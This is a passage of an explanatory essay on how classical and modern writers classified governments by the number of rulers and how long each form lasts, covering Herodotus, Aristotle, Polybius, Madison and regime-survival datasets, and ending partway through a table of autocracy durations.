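# Rule by one, few, all or none: how long each form of government lasts, and what AI could change

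## What does it mean to classify governments by who rules?

Writers on politics have classified governments by how many people rule since at least the fifth century BCE. The original scheme had three classes: rule by one person, by a few, and by the many or all. Some modern writers add a fourth, rule by none. The words monarchy, oligarchy, democracy and anarchy come from Greek names for these classes. From the start, people used the scheme to argue about which kind of government lasts. Artificial intelligence has reopened that argument, because a ruler who can get work and obedience from machines may need fewer people.

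### The debate in Herodotus

*The Persians Reject Democracy/Darius' State*, an extract from the third book of the Greek historian Herodotus's *History*, presents a debate among Persian nobles about the three forms. Seven nobles had overthrown two brothers who had seized the throne, and a few days later they met to decide how Persia should be governed.

Otanes argued for rule by the many. He thought that being free to do as he likes and answering to nobody would corrupt even the best of men if he were made king. Having plenty makes a king proud, and envy, which is natural to everyone, makes him resent his most virtuous subjects and listen to slanderers. In the end he sets aside the laws, kills without trial and assaults women. Under the rule of the many, Otanes said, officials get their posts by lot and must answer for what they do, and the people decide on policy together. He called this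 isonomy, or equality under the law.

Megabyzus agreed with everything Otanes had said against kings but opposed giving power to the people. He argued that a tyrant at least knows what he is doing, whereas a crowd has had no teaching and rushes into public business like a river in flood. He wanted to give the government to a group of the worthiest men, which he said would include the conspirators themselves.

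Darius argued for one ruler. He said that if each form is compared at its best, none is better than rule by the best man in the state. He also claimed that the other two forms end in monarchy. In an oligarchy, able men compete for first place until their rivalry leads to hatred and bloodshed, and one man ends up ruling. In a democracy, corrupt officials band together to protect one another until a champion of the people stops them and is so admired that he becomes king. Darius added that the Persians owed their freedom to one man and should keep the laws of their forefathers. The four nobles who had not spoken voted with him.

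Darius judged monarchy by its best example and the other forms by how they go wrong, and he never answered Otanes's point about the corruption of good men. Nor did he explain how anyone would find the best man. The nobles eventually agreed to give the throne to the candidate whose horse neighed first after sunrise, and Darius's groom used a mare to rig the contest. These objections don't refute Darius's claim that the other forms end in monarchy, which resembles the theories of decay that Plato and Polybius later developed.

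Herodotus admitted that many Greeks did not believe the Persians had made these speeches, but he insisted that they had. Scholars still disagree about this, according to *The "Constitutional Debate" in Herodotus*, a set of course notes from the University of Vermont. Lane (2026), in *Plato to Polybius on Constitutional Change*, points out that the speakers use the Greek political vocabulary of the late fifth century, which suggests that the arguments are Greek, whatever the Persians said. Lane also paraphrases the debate as a full cycle, in which monarchy in turn falls to the few. But in Herodotus's text, rule by the few and rule by the many both lead to monarchy, and no speaker describes how monarchy gives way to another form of government.

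### Aristotle's six constitutions

Otanes had a bad king in mind and Darius a good one, so they were partly arguing about different things. About a century after Herodotus, Aristotle's *Politics* separately considered whether one, a few or many people hold supreme authority and whose benefit they pursue. He called a government true if its rulers govern for the common interest, and a perversion if they govern for themselves. Together, the two distinctions give six constitutions.

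| Who rules | For the common good | For the rulers' own good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | Kingship | Tyranny (serves the monarch) |
| A few | Aristocracy | Oligarchy (serves the wealthy) |
| The many | Polity, or constitutional government | Democracy (serves the needy) |

The last cell may surprise modern readers, because Aristotle used "democracy" as the name for a corrupt form of government. He thought it the most tolerable of the corrupt forms and tyranny the worst. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Political Theory* (1998) traces the sixfold scheme to Plato's *Statesman*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle*, the scheme remained in use until Machiavelli, nearly 2,000 years later.

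Aristotle's "common good" meant the good of the citizens, a group that excluded women, slaves and manual labourers. Even in Athens, the most democratic of the Greek cities, citizens never made up more than 15 percent of the population, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Whether Athens had rule by the many or by a minority therefore depends on whether one counts only citizens or all inhabitants. Any other count of rulers also depends on who was eligible to rule.

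Aristotle raised a problem with this scheme soon after setting it out. If most citizens are rich and they hold power, the government is a democracy by number, even though the rich govern. If the poor are a minority and rule because they are stronger, it is an oligarchy by number. Defining each form by both number and wealth does not solve the problem. If oligarchy means rule by the rich few and democracy means rule by the poor many, then rule by a rich majority or a poor minority has no name.

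Later in the book Aristotle illustrated the problem with an imagined city of 1,300 people, where 1,000 are rich and exclude the other 300, who are poor but free, from government. Nobody, he wrote, will call this a democracy. He also gave the real example of Colophon, a Greek city in Asia Minor where most of the inhabitants owned large properties before a war with Lydia. He cited a report that the Ethiopians gave out offices by height. Tall men are few, so on a purely numerical definition that would be an oligarchy as well.

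Aristotle concluded that the number of rulers is an "accident", meaning a feature that usually accompanies a thing without making it what it is. The rich happen to be few everywhere and the poor many, but a government is an oligarchy if its rulers hold power because of their wealth, and a democracy if the poor rule. He thought wealth mattered more than all the other differences between people because most social roles overlap. The same man can be a farmer and a soldier, or a councillor and a judge, but nobody can be rich and poor at once. The rich and the poor are therefore opposing parties, and whichever prevails forms the government.

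Aristotle did not fully keep to this view. Soon after the example of the 1,300, he defined democracy as government by the free who are also poor and in the majority, and oligarchy as government by the rich and noble who are also few. These definitions make number matter again, so Colophon fits neither. His inconsistency is reasonable because the two tests are useful for different things. The interest that rulers share is probably the better guide to what they will do with power. Their number bears more directly on how their rule can end, since a single ruler can die overnight, which rarely happens to a whole council and never to an electorate.

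Political scientists still face the same choice. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014), a catalogue of dictatorships since the Second World War, classifies governments by the interests that the leading group represents, regardless of the group's size. If officers from one ethnic group overthrow a junta of officers from another, it records a new regime, although a handful of soldiers rules both before and after.

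### Rule by none

The fourth class, rule by none, has a small precedent in Herodotus. When the vote went against him, Otanes withdrew from the contest for the throne, saying he wished neither to rule nor to be ruled. In return, he asked that no king ever command him or his descendants, and the others agreed. Herodotus reported that the family was still free in his own day and obeyed the king only as far as it chose, though it had to keep Persian law.

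If everybody had that exemption and there were no king, there would be no government at all, which is the plainest sense of rule by none. This category includes peoples who have never had a state and countries whose state has collapsed. Geddes and colleagues classify countries "lacking a central government" separately so that researchers don't count years of anarchy as years of dictatorship.

"Rule by none" can also mean a working government for which nobody can be held responsible. In *Reflections on Violence*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969) called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody" and warned that this "is not no-rule". Unlike people without a government, people under such a bureaucracy still receive plenty of orders, but they can find no one who will answer for those orders.

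### Formal and actual rule

A label can fit a country's constitution and still misdescribe how it is governed. Aristotle noticed that people may run a city democratically under undemocratic laws, and the reverse. He thought this was most common after a revolution, when the winners hold power but leave the old laws in force.

Before August 1953, Mohammad Reza Shah Pahlavi reigned in Iran, but an elected prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddeq, ran the government and held real power. A coup that month removed Mosaddeq, and from then on the Shah ruled in person. A classification based only on who held the throne would put Iran under rule by one in both periods. In *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, a study of more than 1,900 regimes in 197 countries and other territories, Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018) rely on the written rules unless the real ones differ, as in many dictatorships,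 in which case they use the real ones.

The usual definition of a regime therefore includes both the formal and informal rules that decide who leads a country and how those leaders stay in power. A change of leader under the same rules, such as after an ordinary election defeat, is not a change of regime.

Deciding when the rules have changed enough to count as a new regime takes judgement. Geddes and colleagues count one Iranian regime from 1925 to 1979, while Djuve and colleagues split the same period at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and again at the coup of 1953. For the countries and years that both datasets cover, Geddes and colleagues have 280 autocratic regimes and 207 democratic episodes, while Djuve and colleagues have 925 regimes. (An autocracy is any regime whose leaders do not owe their office to free and fair competitive elections, so it may be rule by one or by a few.) A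 lower threshold for change makes regimes look shorter-lived, so lifespans from the two datasets should not be compared.

### What "stable" can mean

People who call a government stable may mean that a ruler has stayed in office, that a regime has lasted, or that a form of rule has persisted across countries. One of these can end while another continues, and Iran is again an example. On 28 February 2026 Israeli and American airstrikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Hafezi and McDowall (2026), in *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*, reported that his son Mojtaba received the post a week later and then stayed out of sight. Ali Khamenei's tenure had ended, but the Islamic Republic, which dates from 1979, remained in place.

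Who actually ruled in those months is less clear. In July, Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) described a group of military, clerical and civilian figures making the decisions. By December, Azizi's opinion piece *Tehran Games* (2026) described Mojtaba Khamenei as consolidating power. If both accounts are right, rule passed from one man to a few and began to pass back to one within a year, while the top office kept the same title.

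Regimes often outlive their leaders. Geddes and colleagues found that between 1946 and 2010, only about 45 percent of leadership changes in autocracies brought a change of regime, and more than half of the autocratic regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy. Counting every fallen dictator as a fallen regime therefore underestimates the stability of autocracies by about 50 percent, while counting a fall only when democracy follows overestimates their survival by 100 percent.

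A form of rule can last even if no single regime of that form does. Darius's claim was about the form, since he argued that monarchy would always come back and said nothing about how long any king would last. Suppose that one in ten one-man regimes falls each year, and that another one-man regime replaces nine out of ten of those. Then only one in a hundred countries under one-man rule leaves it each year.

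### Hazard and half-life

Researchers measure how long regimes last by the hazard, which is the probability that a regime still standing ends within the next year. The average lifespan of regimes that have ended is a poor measure because it leaves out the many that still exist. The half-life is the time it takes for half of a group of regimes to fall. Both the hazard and the half-life can be calculated the same way for rulers.

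If the hazard is a constant h, a share 1 − h of the group survives each year, and a share (1 − h)^t survives t years. Setting that share equal to one half and taking logarithms gives:

half-life = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − h)

At a hazard of 5 percent a year, the half-life is −0.693 divided by −0.0513, or about 13.5 years. A quarter of the regimes are left after 27 years and an eighth after about 40. The average life is longer, around 20 years, because a few regimes last a very long time. In the invented example above, the one-man regimes have a half-life of about six and a half years. One-man rule as a form loses 1 percent of its countries a year, so its half-life is 69 years.

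The constant hazard is a simplification. It implies that a century-old regime is as likely to fall next year as one that began last spring. Real hazards may decrease as a regime becomes established or increase as a ruler ages, and they may differ between forms of rule. Under the formula, cutting the annual hazard from 1 percent to 0.1 percent lengthens the half-life from 69 years to 693.

AI could change the risk that a regime ends, because regimes usually end through the actions of people inside them. Djuve and colleagues found that the most common ways are coups and transformations led by those already in power. A coup needs soldiers willing to carry it out. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. A ruler with AGI could in principle replace the soldiers, officials and workers, who until now have always been able to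 refuse to cooperate.

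## Why did classical writers think every form decays, and how was the idea used?

Greek writers, too, thought that most governments fall because of the people inside them. Plato described a single path of decline from the best government to the worst. Aristotle collected causes of revolt from dozens of cities. The historian Polybius argued that governments pass through a fixed cycle, and he described a remedy, a constitution that mixes rule by one, by a few and by the many. Later writers used these ideas to defend kings, to warn them and to design republics.

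### Plato's sequence of decline

In Book 8 of *The Republic*, which Plato wrote in the fourth century BCE, Socrates describes how an ideal city would decay through four worse forms of government. The city begins as an aristocracy, which literally means rule by the best, and its rulers own almost nothing. Socrates holds that a government changes only when its rulers fall out with one another, and that even a very small ruling group is safe while it stays united.

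In Plato's account, the first quarrel begins with badly timed births. The rulers decide when couples should have children, and sooner or later they get it wrong, because the right times follow a numerical law that they cannot fully know. The children grow up less fit to rule and neglect education, and within another generation some of the rulers want land and money. They fight with those who prefer the old ways, until the two sides agree to divide the land as private property and enslave the people they used to protect. Plato called the result timocracy, or rule by lovers of honour, and he had Sparta in mind.

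Private wealth turns timocracy into oligarchy. The rulers hoard gold in secret and compete to be richest, and the city comes to honour money more than virtue. The rich then use force or threats to pass a law that bars anyone with less than a set amount of property from government.

Oligarchs create the people who overthrow them. They lend money to reckless young men and buy up their estates. Because they profit from this, they pass neither of the two laws that Socrates says would help, one limiting what people may do with their property and the other making people enter contracts at their own risk. The city fills with ruined men who want revenge, while the rulers' own sons become idle and soft. A lean poor man who fights beside a fat, gasping rich one concludes that the rich keep their money only because nobody has dared to take it. The poor win, kill or banish some of their opponents, and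 share power equally with the rest.

Plato thought democracy falls through too much freedom. Citizens resent all authority and accuse moderate leaders of being oligarchs. Idle politicians take property from the rich, keep most of it and give the rest to the people. When the rich defend themselves, the politicians accuse them of plotting against the people, and eventually the rich do start plotting. The people then choose a champion to protect them. He has opponents killed, asks for a bodyguard and becomes a tyrant. He starts wars so that the people will need a leader, and he gets rid of anyone brave or able. When the people want him gone, he disarms and attacks them.

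Plato's account of decay was mainly a moral argument rather than a history. McAleer, in *The Decline and Fall of the Ideal City-Soul*, explains that Socrates traces the decay to settle whether a just life makes a person better off than an unjust one, using an analogy between a city and a soul. Each form of government therefore comes with a matching type of man, and each man is a son who departs from his father's way of life. The oligarchic man, for instance, sees his father ruined in public life and turns to making money. This moral purpose probably explains why every city in the sequence is worse than the one before. At the end of Book V of the *Politics*, Aristotle complained that Plato never explained what follows a tyranny, and he gave examples of tyrannies that had turned into oligarchies, democracies and other tyrannies. Some of the individual steps are more plausible than the order,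 since oligarchs could ruin their neighbours and so make enemies in any city, whether or not it had once been ideal.

### Aristotle on faction

Aristotle replaced Plato's single path of decay with a long list of causes of stasis. This Greek word for conflict between factions covered anything from a private feud to civil war.

Aristotle traced most of this conflict to a disagreement about equality. Democrats reason that because all citizens are equally free, they should be equal in everything, while oligarchs reason that because they own more, they should have more of everything. Both revolt when their share of power falls short of what they think they deserve. Aristotle thought each side was partly right, but that a government built wholly on either principle would not last. People rebel for profit or honour, or because they fear losing them. A revolt may start over an insolent official,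 a threatened prosecution, contempt for a disorderly government, or one part of the city growing out of proportion to the rest.

Some of Aristotle's examples involve no moral decline. Tarentum became a democracy after many of its leading men died in a lost battle. Elsewhere, a law might set a property qualification for office that only a few people could meet, and then long prosperity would multiply property values until everyone qualified. Aristotle advised cities to compare valuations every year, or every three or five years in larger cities, and to adjust the threshold. He also noticed that power shifted towards whoever had won a war. Athenian democracy grew stronger after common people serving in the fleet defeated the Persians at Salamis.

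Aristotle thought democracy was safer than oligarchy, because oligarchs can fall out with one another as well as with the people, while the people seldom quarrel seriously among themselves. He thought the safest of the imperfect governments was one based on a large middle class. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he believed that people with moderate wealth find it easiest to follow reason and are less likely than the rich or the poor to treat others unjustly. But he agreed with Plato that a united oligarchy is hard to destroy from within. His example was Pharsalus, where a few men governed a large city because they got on well with each other.

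He also described two opposite ways for a tyrant to stay in power. The traditional way is to keep subjects humble, suspicious and powerless. The tyrant kills outstanding men, bans clubs and common meals, makes people spend their time where he can watch them, and employs spies. He keeps the population poor and busy with taxes, wars and building works, and Aristotle included the pyramids among these works. Most of these measures are based on the idea that people do not overthrow a tyrant until they trust one another.

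The other method is to behave like a king. The tyrant publishes accounts of public money, hides his vices, hands out honours himself and leaves punishment to officials and courts. When he promotes one man, he promotes a second to watch the first. He must still keep enough force to rule people who don't want him. Aristotle thought real kings last longest when they accept limits on their power. He told a story about Theopompus, a Spartan king who had given up some of his powers. When his wife asked if he was ashamed to leave his sons less power than he had inherited, he replied that it would last longer.

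Aristotle advised tyrants on how to stay in power, although he called tyranny the worst form of government. *Ethical Politics or Political Realism* links this advice to his belief that human life is barely possible outside a political community, so even a bad government's stability has some value. He did not expect the advice to work for long, since he ranked tyranny and oligarchy as the shortest-lived forms. The longest tyranny he knew of, that of Orthagoras and his descendants at Sicyon, lasted a hundred years. The family of Cypselus held Corinth for about 73 years.

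### Polybius's cycle

Polybius was a Greek politician whom the Romans took to Italy as a hostage in the second century BCE. He wanted to explain how Rome had come to dominate nearly the whole known world in less than 53 years, and he believed that a state's constitution is the main cause of its success or failure. *Polybius Book 6.2-11, 43-57*, a translated extract from his *Histories*, contains his theory of the cycle of constitutions (in Greek, anacyclosis). He thought Plato's account too subtle for most readers and offered a shorter one:

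1. Monarchy. A flood, famine or similar disaster destroys most of humanity and all its skills. The survivors gather in herds, like other animals, and the strongest man leads them.
2. Kingship. People see someone mistreat a parent or a rescuer, imagine suffering the same themselves, and so develop ideas of duty and justice. When the leader rewards and punishes according to these ideas, they obey him willingly, even after he has grown old and weak.
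3. Tyranny. The office becomes hereditary. Heirs who have always had safety and plenty demand special clothes, special food and any sexual partner they want. The noblest of their subjects begin to conspire.
4. Aristocracy. The people overthrow the tyrant and, out of gratitude, entrust the government to the men who led them. These men put the common interest first.
5. Oligarchy. Their children inherit power without having known misfortune or equality, and turn to greed, drink and rape. The people kill or banish them.
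6. Democracy. The people remember both the tyrant and the oligarchs, so they trust neither a king nor a small group and take charge themselves.
7. Mob rule. The founders' grandchildren take equality and free speech for granted. Rich men who want to stand above the rest bribe the people, who get used to living at others' expense. A bold leader too poor to hold office then turns them to massacre and plunder, until they are savages again and accept a master.

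Steps 3, 5 and 7 have the same cause. A government's founders suffered under the previous one and act with that in mind, but their heirs lack that experience and stop valuing what they have. A kingship or an aristocracy decays under the rulers' children, while a democracy lasts until the founders' grandchildren, because it is safe as long as some people who lived under the oligarchy are still alive.

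### What the cycle assumes

This works only if people inherit power or privilege. Polybius said explicitly that kings and aristocrats did. In a democracy, citizens inherit equality, and the trouble starts when rich ones want more. Aristotle had observed something similar in tyrannies. He wrote that most men who seized a tyranny kept it, while most heirs lost it almost at once because luxury had made them contemptible. Periander is a large exception in Aristotle's own figures. He inherited Corinth from his father, Cypselus, and ruled for about 40 years, ten years longer than Cypselus had.

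Polybius's cycle also depends on the heirs forgetting, because he assumed that people value equality only if they, or older people around them, have lived without it. But Aristotle thought that educating the young in the spirit of the constitution did more than anything else to preserve it, although every city in his day neglected this. Polybius described a Roman custom that seems designed to prevent forgetting. At the funeral of a distinguished man, people wearing masks of his dead ancestors rode to the forum in chariots, and a speaker recounted what each ancestor had done. Polybius said that this inspired young men to endure anything for the state. If he was right, a government can at least slow the forgetting.

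The cycle also needs resentment that leads to action. Subjects must notice how their rulers live, become angry, find leaders and trust one another enough to follow them. A tyrant using the traditional method Aristotle described tries to prevent this. How long people remember past rulers also matters. Democracy follows oligarchy only because the people still remember the kings, and it fails because they later forget the oligarchs as the older generation dies, which Polybius took for granted.

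He left foreign conquest out of the theory because, he said, external causes follow no fixed rule. He also declined to discuss Athens, the most famous Greek democracy, at length, because he thought it had not developed normally and its success had been brief. He wrote that someone who understands the cycle may be wrong about how long a change will take but will seldom be wrong about what comes next. The theory therefore gives the order of the forms but not how long each one lasts. The cities Aristotle describes change form in almost every direction, which is evidence against a fixed order. The idea that heirs undervalue what they never had to fight for does not depend on that order, and it is the more plausible part of the theory.

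### The mixed constitution

Polybius compared the vice in each simple form of government to rust in iron or worms in timber, which destroy the material from inside even if nothing else harms it. His remedy was to combine kingship, aristocracy and democracy in one constitution, so that each would restrain the others.

Greek writers meant different things by a mixture, and Lane separates three of them. The first is blending, as in a cake batter, after which nobody can pick out the ingredients. The historian Thucydides praised a government of this kind at Athens in 411 BCE as a balanced mixture of the few and the many. Aristotle would have called a fully blended constitution "middle" instead of mixed, because it works by making citizens alike. Lane's second kind is coexistence, in which oligarchic and democratic elements stay separate within the same constitution. A city might, for example,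 use different fines to get rich and poor citizens to take part in politics. Aristotle's test for a good mixture was that people could describe the same constitution as a democracy and as an oligarchy. The third kind is active counterbalancing, in which each element has the power to stop the others when they go too far. Only this kind fits the usual definition of a mixed constitution, where elements of rule by one, few and many hold real power and check one another. (Many modern regimes combine democratic and autocratic features, but those features need not check each other.)

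Polybius thought the parts of Sparta's government actively balanced one another. Sparta had two kings, a council of elders who served for life, and an assembly of citizens, a design he credited to the lawgiver Lycurgus. The kings were restrained by fear of the people, who in turn feared the elders. The elders kept the balance by supporting whichever side was weaker. Lane cites a similar account by the later biographer Plutarch, in which 28 elders sided with the kings against too much democracy and with the people against tyranny.

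Rome replaced its kings with two consuls, elected for a year, who governed alongside a Senate and popular assemblies. In *Rome at the End of the Punic Wars*, another extract from the same book, Polybius explained how each of the three could obstruct the others. A consul in the field had almost absolute authority, but his army received no grain, clothing or pay unless the Senate ordered it. When he left office, he had to answer to the people for his actions. The Senate controlled the treasury and dealt with foreign embassies, but only the people could pass laws or sentence anyone to death. A single tribune, an official who represented the people's interests, could stop the Senate from meeting. Polybius thought that a foreign threat would make all three cooperate, and that in peacetime each would be too afraid of the others to overreach.

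The constitutions of Sparta and Rome divided power only among citizens. Lane notes that Sparta's citizens were a very small group who ruthlessly exploited the populations under them, and that Polybius overlooked how Roman voting favoured the rich. If all inhabitants are counted, Sparta was an oligarchy with good internal checks.

Polybius also said that stability is only one possible aim. Lycurgus's laws kept Sparta united and safe at home, but the iron money they introduced was useless abroad, so the Spartans had to beg the Persians for funds once they tried to dominate Greece. Rome had reached its mixed constitution through struggle and disaster, without a lawgiver, and he judged it better for a state that wanted an empire.

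### Can a mixed constitution escape the cycle?

If every constitution decays by nature, it is hard to see how a mixed one could be an exception. Scholars have argued about this for more than a century. F. W. Walbank reviewed the debate in *Polybius on the Roman Constitution* (1943). In 1902 Otto Cuntz proposed that Polybius had first believed in Rome's stability and then added the passages about decline after the political violence of 133 BCE. In 1936 L. Zancan argued that Polybius had not changed his mind, but had borrowed one theory to explain Rome's success and another to explain its signs of decay, and had never reconciled them.

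Walbank agreed with Zancan that Polybius could hardly have called mixed constitutions immortal, since Lycurgus's Sparta no longer existed and Polybius claimed only that it had kept its freedom longer than any other state on record. But Walbank objected that if Rome declines simply because everything in nature does, Polybius had no need to describe a cycle of six forms replacing one another, a sequence that fits none of his mixed states.

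The contradiction is smaller if mixing forms of government only delays decay. Polybius's explanation for Rome's eventual fall is still odd, because the checks that prevent decay in a struggling state also produce the success that undermines them. The mixture would make Rome supreme, and supremacy would bring wealth, extravagance and fierce competition for office. The people, angry at greedy men and flattered by ambitious ones, would refuse to obey their leaders or even to be their equals. Lane reports that the state would then call itself free and democratic but actually be under mob rule.

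In the century after Polybius died, around 118 BCE, competition for office became violent, much as he had forecast. But commanders with loyal armies fought the decisive civil wars, and by 27 BCE one of them, Augustus, ruled alone. This outcome arguably fits Polybius's cycle, which also ends with a master taking over after a period of violence. Still, he had relied on the Senate's control of supplies to restrain generals, and this check failed.

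### Machiavelli on conflict

More than 1,600 years later, Machiavelli retold the cycle almost step by step, including the degenerate heirs, in *Discourses on the First Ten Books of Titus Livius* (published in 1531, after his death). He gave popular government even less time than Polybius had, only about as long as the generation that founded it. He also doubted that many states complete the cycle, because a republic weakened by repeated changes is likely to fall under the control of a better organised neighbour first. The external causes that Polybius had set aside may therefore end most governments before the internal ones can complete the cycle.

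Machiavelli used the scheme to advise founders of states. He argued that all six simple forms are defective, because the good ones do not last and the bad ones are harmful, so a wise lawgiver combines rule by a prince, the nobles and the people, with each watching the others. As evidence he compared Sparta, whose constitution he said had lasted over 800 years, with Athens, where Solon set up a purely popular government and lived to see a tyrant replace it. The 800-year figure is not reliable. Lane points out that Plato, Xenophon and Aristotle had all seen Sparta's institutions deteriorating in the fourth century BCE.

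Machiavelli's original contribution was to argue that the quarrels between Senate and people, which other writers had treated as a defect, made Rome free and powerful. After the Romans expelled their kings, they had consuls and a Senate but nothing to represent the people. The people revolted against the nobles' insolence, and the nobles had to accept the tribunes to keep some of their power. On this account, conflict created the balance, and a lawgiver who suppressed all conflict would have prevented it. Aristotle had looked for ways to reduce faction, but Machiavelli thought a republic that wanted to expand had to tolerate it.

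### Bodin and Hobbes against mixture

Jean Bodin, a French jurist, denied that a mixed constitution was possible. He published his *Six Books of the Commonwealth* in 1576, during France's wars of religion, when some Protestant writers were arguing that representatives of the people could resist or depose a king. Bodin defined sovereignty as the absolute and perpetual power in a state, and said its first mark was the power to make law for everyone. He argued that if a king, nobles and people could each give laws to the others, no one would be left to obey. He concluded that either one of the three has the final word or they fight until one does.

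Bodin therefore still classified states by the number of rulers but allowed only three forms, according to whether one person, a minority or the majority holds sovereignty. He reclassified Sparta as an aristocracy and Rome as a democracy. He explained apparent mixtures by distinguishing the form of a state from the way it is governed. For instance, a state whose king opens offices to all his subjects is governed democratically but is still a monarchy. Bodin used this argument to justify undivided royal authority.

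Thomas Hobbes made a similar argument in *Leviathan* (1651), which he wrote after a war between the English king and Parliament. In Chapter 19 he recognised only monarchy, aristocracy and democracy as forms of government. He wrote that people who dislike a monarchy call it tyranny, those who dislike an aristocracy call it oligarchy, and those who dislike a democracy call it anarchy. He thus rejected Aristotle's distinction between true and corrupt governments, and with it a common justification for rebellion.

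Hobbes preferred monarchy, mainly for practical reasons. He argued that a king cannot disagree with himself out of envy or self-interest, while an assembly can, even to the point of civil war. He also thought a king's private interest is closer to the public interest, because a ruler cannot be rich or secure if his subjects are poor and weak. Monarchy is weakest when the ruler dies, because his death could return everyone to the lawless condition Hobbes feared most. Hobbes therefore held that a sovereign must be able to name a successor, a right he called an "artificial eternity". Polybius had thought that decay began with hereditary succession, but Hobbes believed a government could outlive its ruler only through an orderly succession.

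In chapter 29, as Lane recounts, Hobbes described mixed government as the division of a commonwealth into three factions. He thought it caused the civil conflict it was supposed to cure. When the parts cannot agree, Hobbes thought, somebody must decide, and if the constitution names nobody, war will settle the matter. Polybius expected the parts to compromise because each fears the others. Rome gives some support to both views, since its government worked for centuries with several bodies that could block one another and then broke down in civil war.

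### Montesquieu and Madison

Montesquieu, a French nobleman and former judge, regrouped the forms in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). He put democracy and aristocracy together as republics and split rule by one into monarchy, where the ruler governs by fixed laws, and despotism, where the ruler governs by whim. In a monarchy, the laws were binding because "intermediate" powers, such as a nobility and independent courts, could stand in the king's way. The classification served as a warning to French kings that they would become despots if they destroyed these bodies.

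Montesquieu also gave each form a "principle", a motive that kept it going: civic virtue in a democracy, moderation in an aristocracy, honour in a monarchy and fear in a despotism. He thought that governments usually begin to decay when their principle does. A democracy, for example, can lose its spirit of equality or carry it so far that nobody will accept an official's authority, a complaint close to Plato's. He also expected republics to survive only in small territories, although several could join in a confederation for defence.

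He also described a constitution meant to protect liberty, based on his idealised picture of England. Different people should make the laws, carry them out and judge cases, so that one power can stop another. This scheme kept the older mixture of forms, with separate chambers for commoners and hereditary nobles and a king who could veto their laws. John Adams, later the second US president, took the idea further in 1787. According to Lane, Adams argued that neither Sparta nor Rome had achieved a real balance, which would have required each part to have a veto.

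James Madison used the same tradition to defend the proposed US Constitution in *The Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays from 1787 and 1788. In the tenth essay he agreed with classical writers about direct democracies, which he said had generally been "as short in their lives as they have been violent in their deaths". He blamed faction, meaning a minority or majority of citizens whose shared passion or interest conflicts with other people's rights or the common good. He thought unequal property was the most lasting source of faction, and Aristotle would have agreed. Madison thought that removing the causes of faction would require either destroying liberty or giving everyone the same opinions, so he tried to control its effects.

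Madison's answer was a large republic with elected representatives. Voters can remove a minority faction. A majority faction is more dangerous, but a large country has so many different interests that an oppressive majority is less likely to form or coordinate. This reversed Montesquieu's view that republics had to be small. Madison admitted that representatives might win votes by intrigue and then betray the people, but he thought this would be harder in large electorates.

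In Federalist 39, Madison used classification to answer critics who doubted that the new government was a republic. He defined a republic as a government that takes all its powers, directly or indirectly, from the great body of the people and is run by officials who serve for limited terms or during good behaviour. Venice, where hereditary nobles held absolute power, did not meet this definition, and neither did England, with its king and House of Lords. The proposed Constitution met it, and also banned titles of nobility.

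That ban left Madison without the separate social orders that Polybius, and to a degree Montesquieu, had relied on for checks. In the fifty-first essay he rejected using a hereditary authority to protect minorities, because it might side with an unjust majority or turn against everyone. He proposed instead to give the officials in each branch the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." Splitting the legislature in two and dividing power between the states and the federal government would add protection. Roman senators and tribunes had represented groups with opposing interests, whereas all of Madison's officials draw their power from the same people. If one party wins every branch, its members may have little reason to check one another.

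## Which forms have lasted longest?

Aristotle and Polybius drew on a few dozen cities to judge how long governments last. Political scientists now have start and end dates for most regimes since the French Revolution. In these records, hereditary monarchies have outlasted nearly every other kind of autocracy, and military governments have usually ended soonest. Democracies are harder to rank. Published estimates of their half-life range from 17 to 244 years, mostly because researchers differ over which democracies to include and what counts as the end of one.

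### How datasets define a regime

Modern datasets rarely count rulers, because they define regimes by how countries choose their leaders. Geddes and colleagues sort most autocracies by whether a royal family, a ruling party, the officer corps or one man's circle controls policy, appointments and the security forces. In the last kind, which they call personalist, no party, army or rule of succession restrains the leader. Monarchies and personalist regimes correspond roughly to rule by one, and party and military regimes to rule by a few, though a king may have to share power with dozens of relatives.

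Different definitions of military rule can put the same government in different classes. Idi Amin, an army general, seized power in Uganda in 1971. A widely used dataset by Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland labels an autocracy military if its leader has ever served in the armed forces, so it lists Amin's government as military. Geddes and colleagues call it personalist, because Amin shut most officers out of decisions. The dataset's definition produces more than twice as many years of military rule as theirs. It also makes Bolivia from 1964 to 1979 look like one military regime, while Geddes and colleagues count three regimes: an alliance between one army faction and civilian groups, a junta of senior officers, and the personal rule of a former colonel.

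How researchers define an ending matters even more. The median autocratic regime in the Geddes data, which cover 1946 to 2010, lasted 14 years. If researchers count an autocracy as ended only when the country becomes a democracy, the median is 23 years in the Cheibub data and 28 years by Polity, an index that runs from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy). If they count every dictator's removal as an end, the average is about seven years. The gap between a regime's length and the time until democracy is greatest for military and personalist regimes, whose median life is eight years but which often give way to another autocracy.

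Polity scores can also mislead in the other direction. Some researchers treat any three-point change in a country's score as the end of a regime. By that rule, Iran's 1979 revolution counts as a step towards democracy because its score rose by several points.

Djuve and colleagues use a lower threshold for change, and so split the Iranian monarchy of 1925 to 1979 into three regimes. They record 45 regimes for Bolivia and 43 for Mexico, but only seven for Sweden and six each for Canada and Japan. Where elections are genuine, they count extending the vote from men to all adults as a change of regime, but not lowering the voting age from 20 to 18. Some democratic regimes therefore end in their data when the country became more democratic.

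### Autocracies since 1946

*Regime legitimation, elite cohesion and the durability of autocratic regime types* (Kailitz and Stockemer, 2017) compared six kinds of autocracy between 1946 and 2009. It separated communist regimes from other one-party states. It also treated electoral autocracies as a separate class, in which several parties compete but the elections are unfair or the winner faces no effective limits.

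The average duration across all six was 13.7 years. Kailitz and Stockemer also estimated each type's hazard with a logistic regression, a statistical model that relates the odds of an event to several factors at once. The risks below are for an imaginary country in the 1990s that does not depend on oil or other natural resources and has median values for every other factor.

| Type of autocracy | Mean duration (years) | Yearly risk of falling | Yearly risk after adding legislatures and repression to the model |
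| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruling monarchy | 21.6 | 3.6% | 1.6% |
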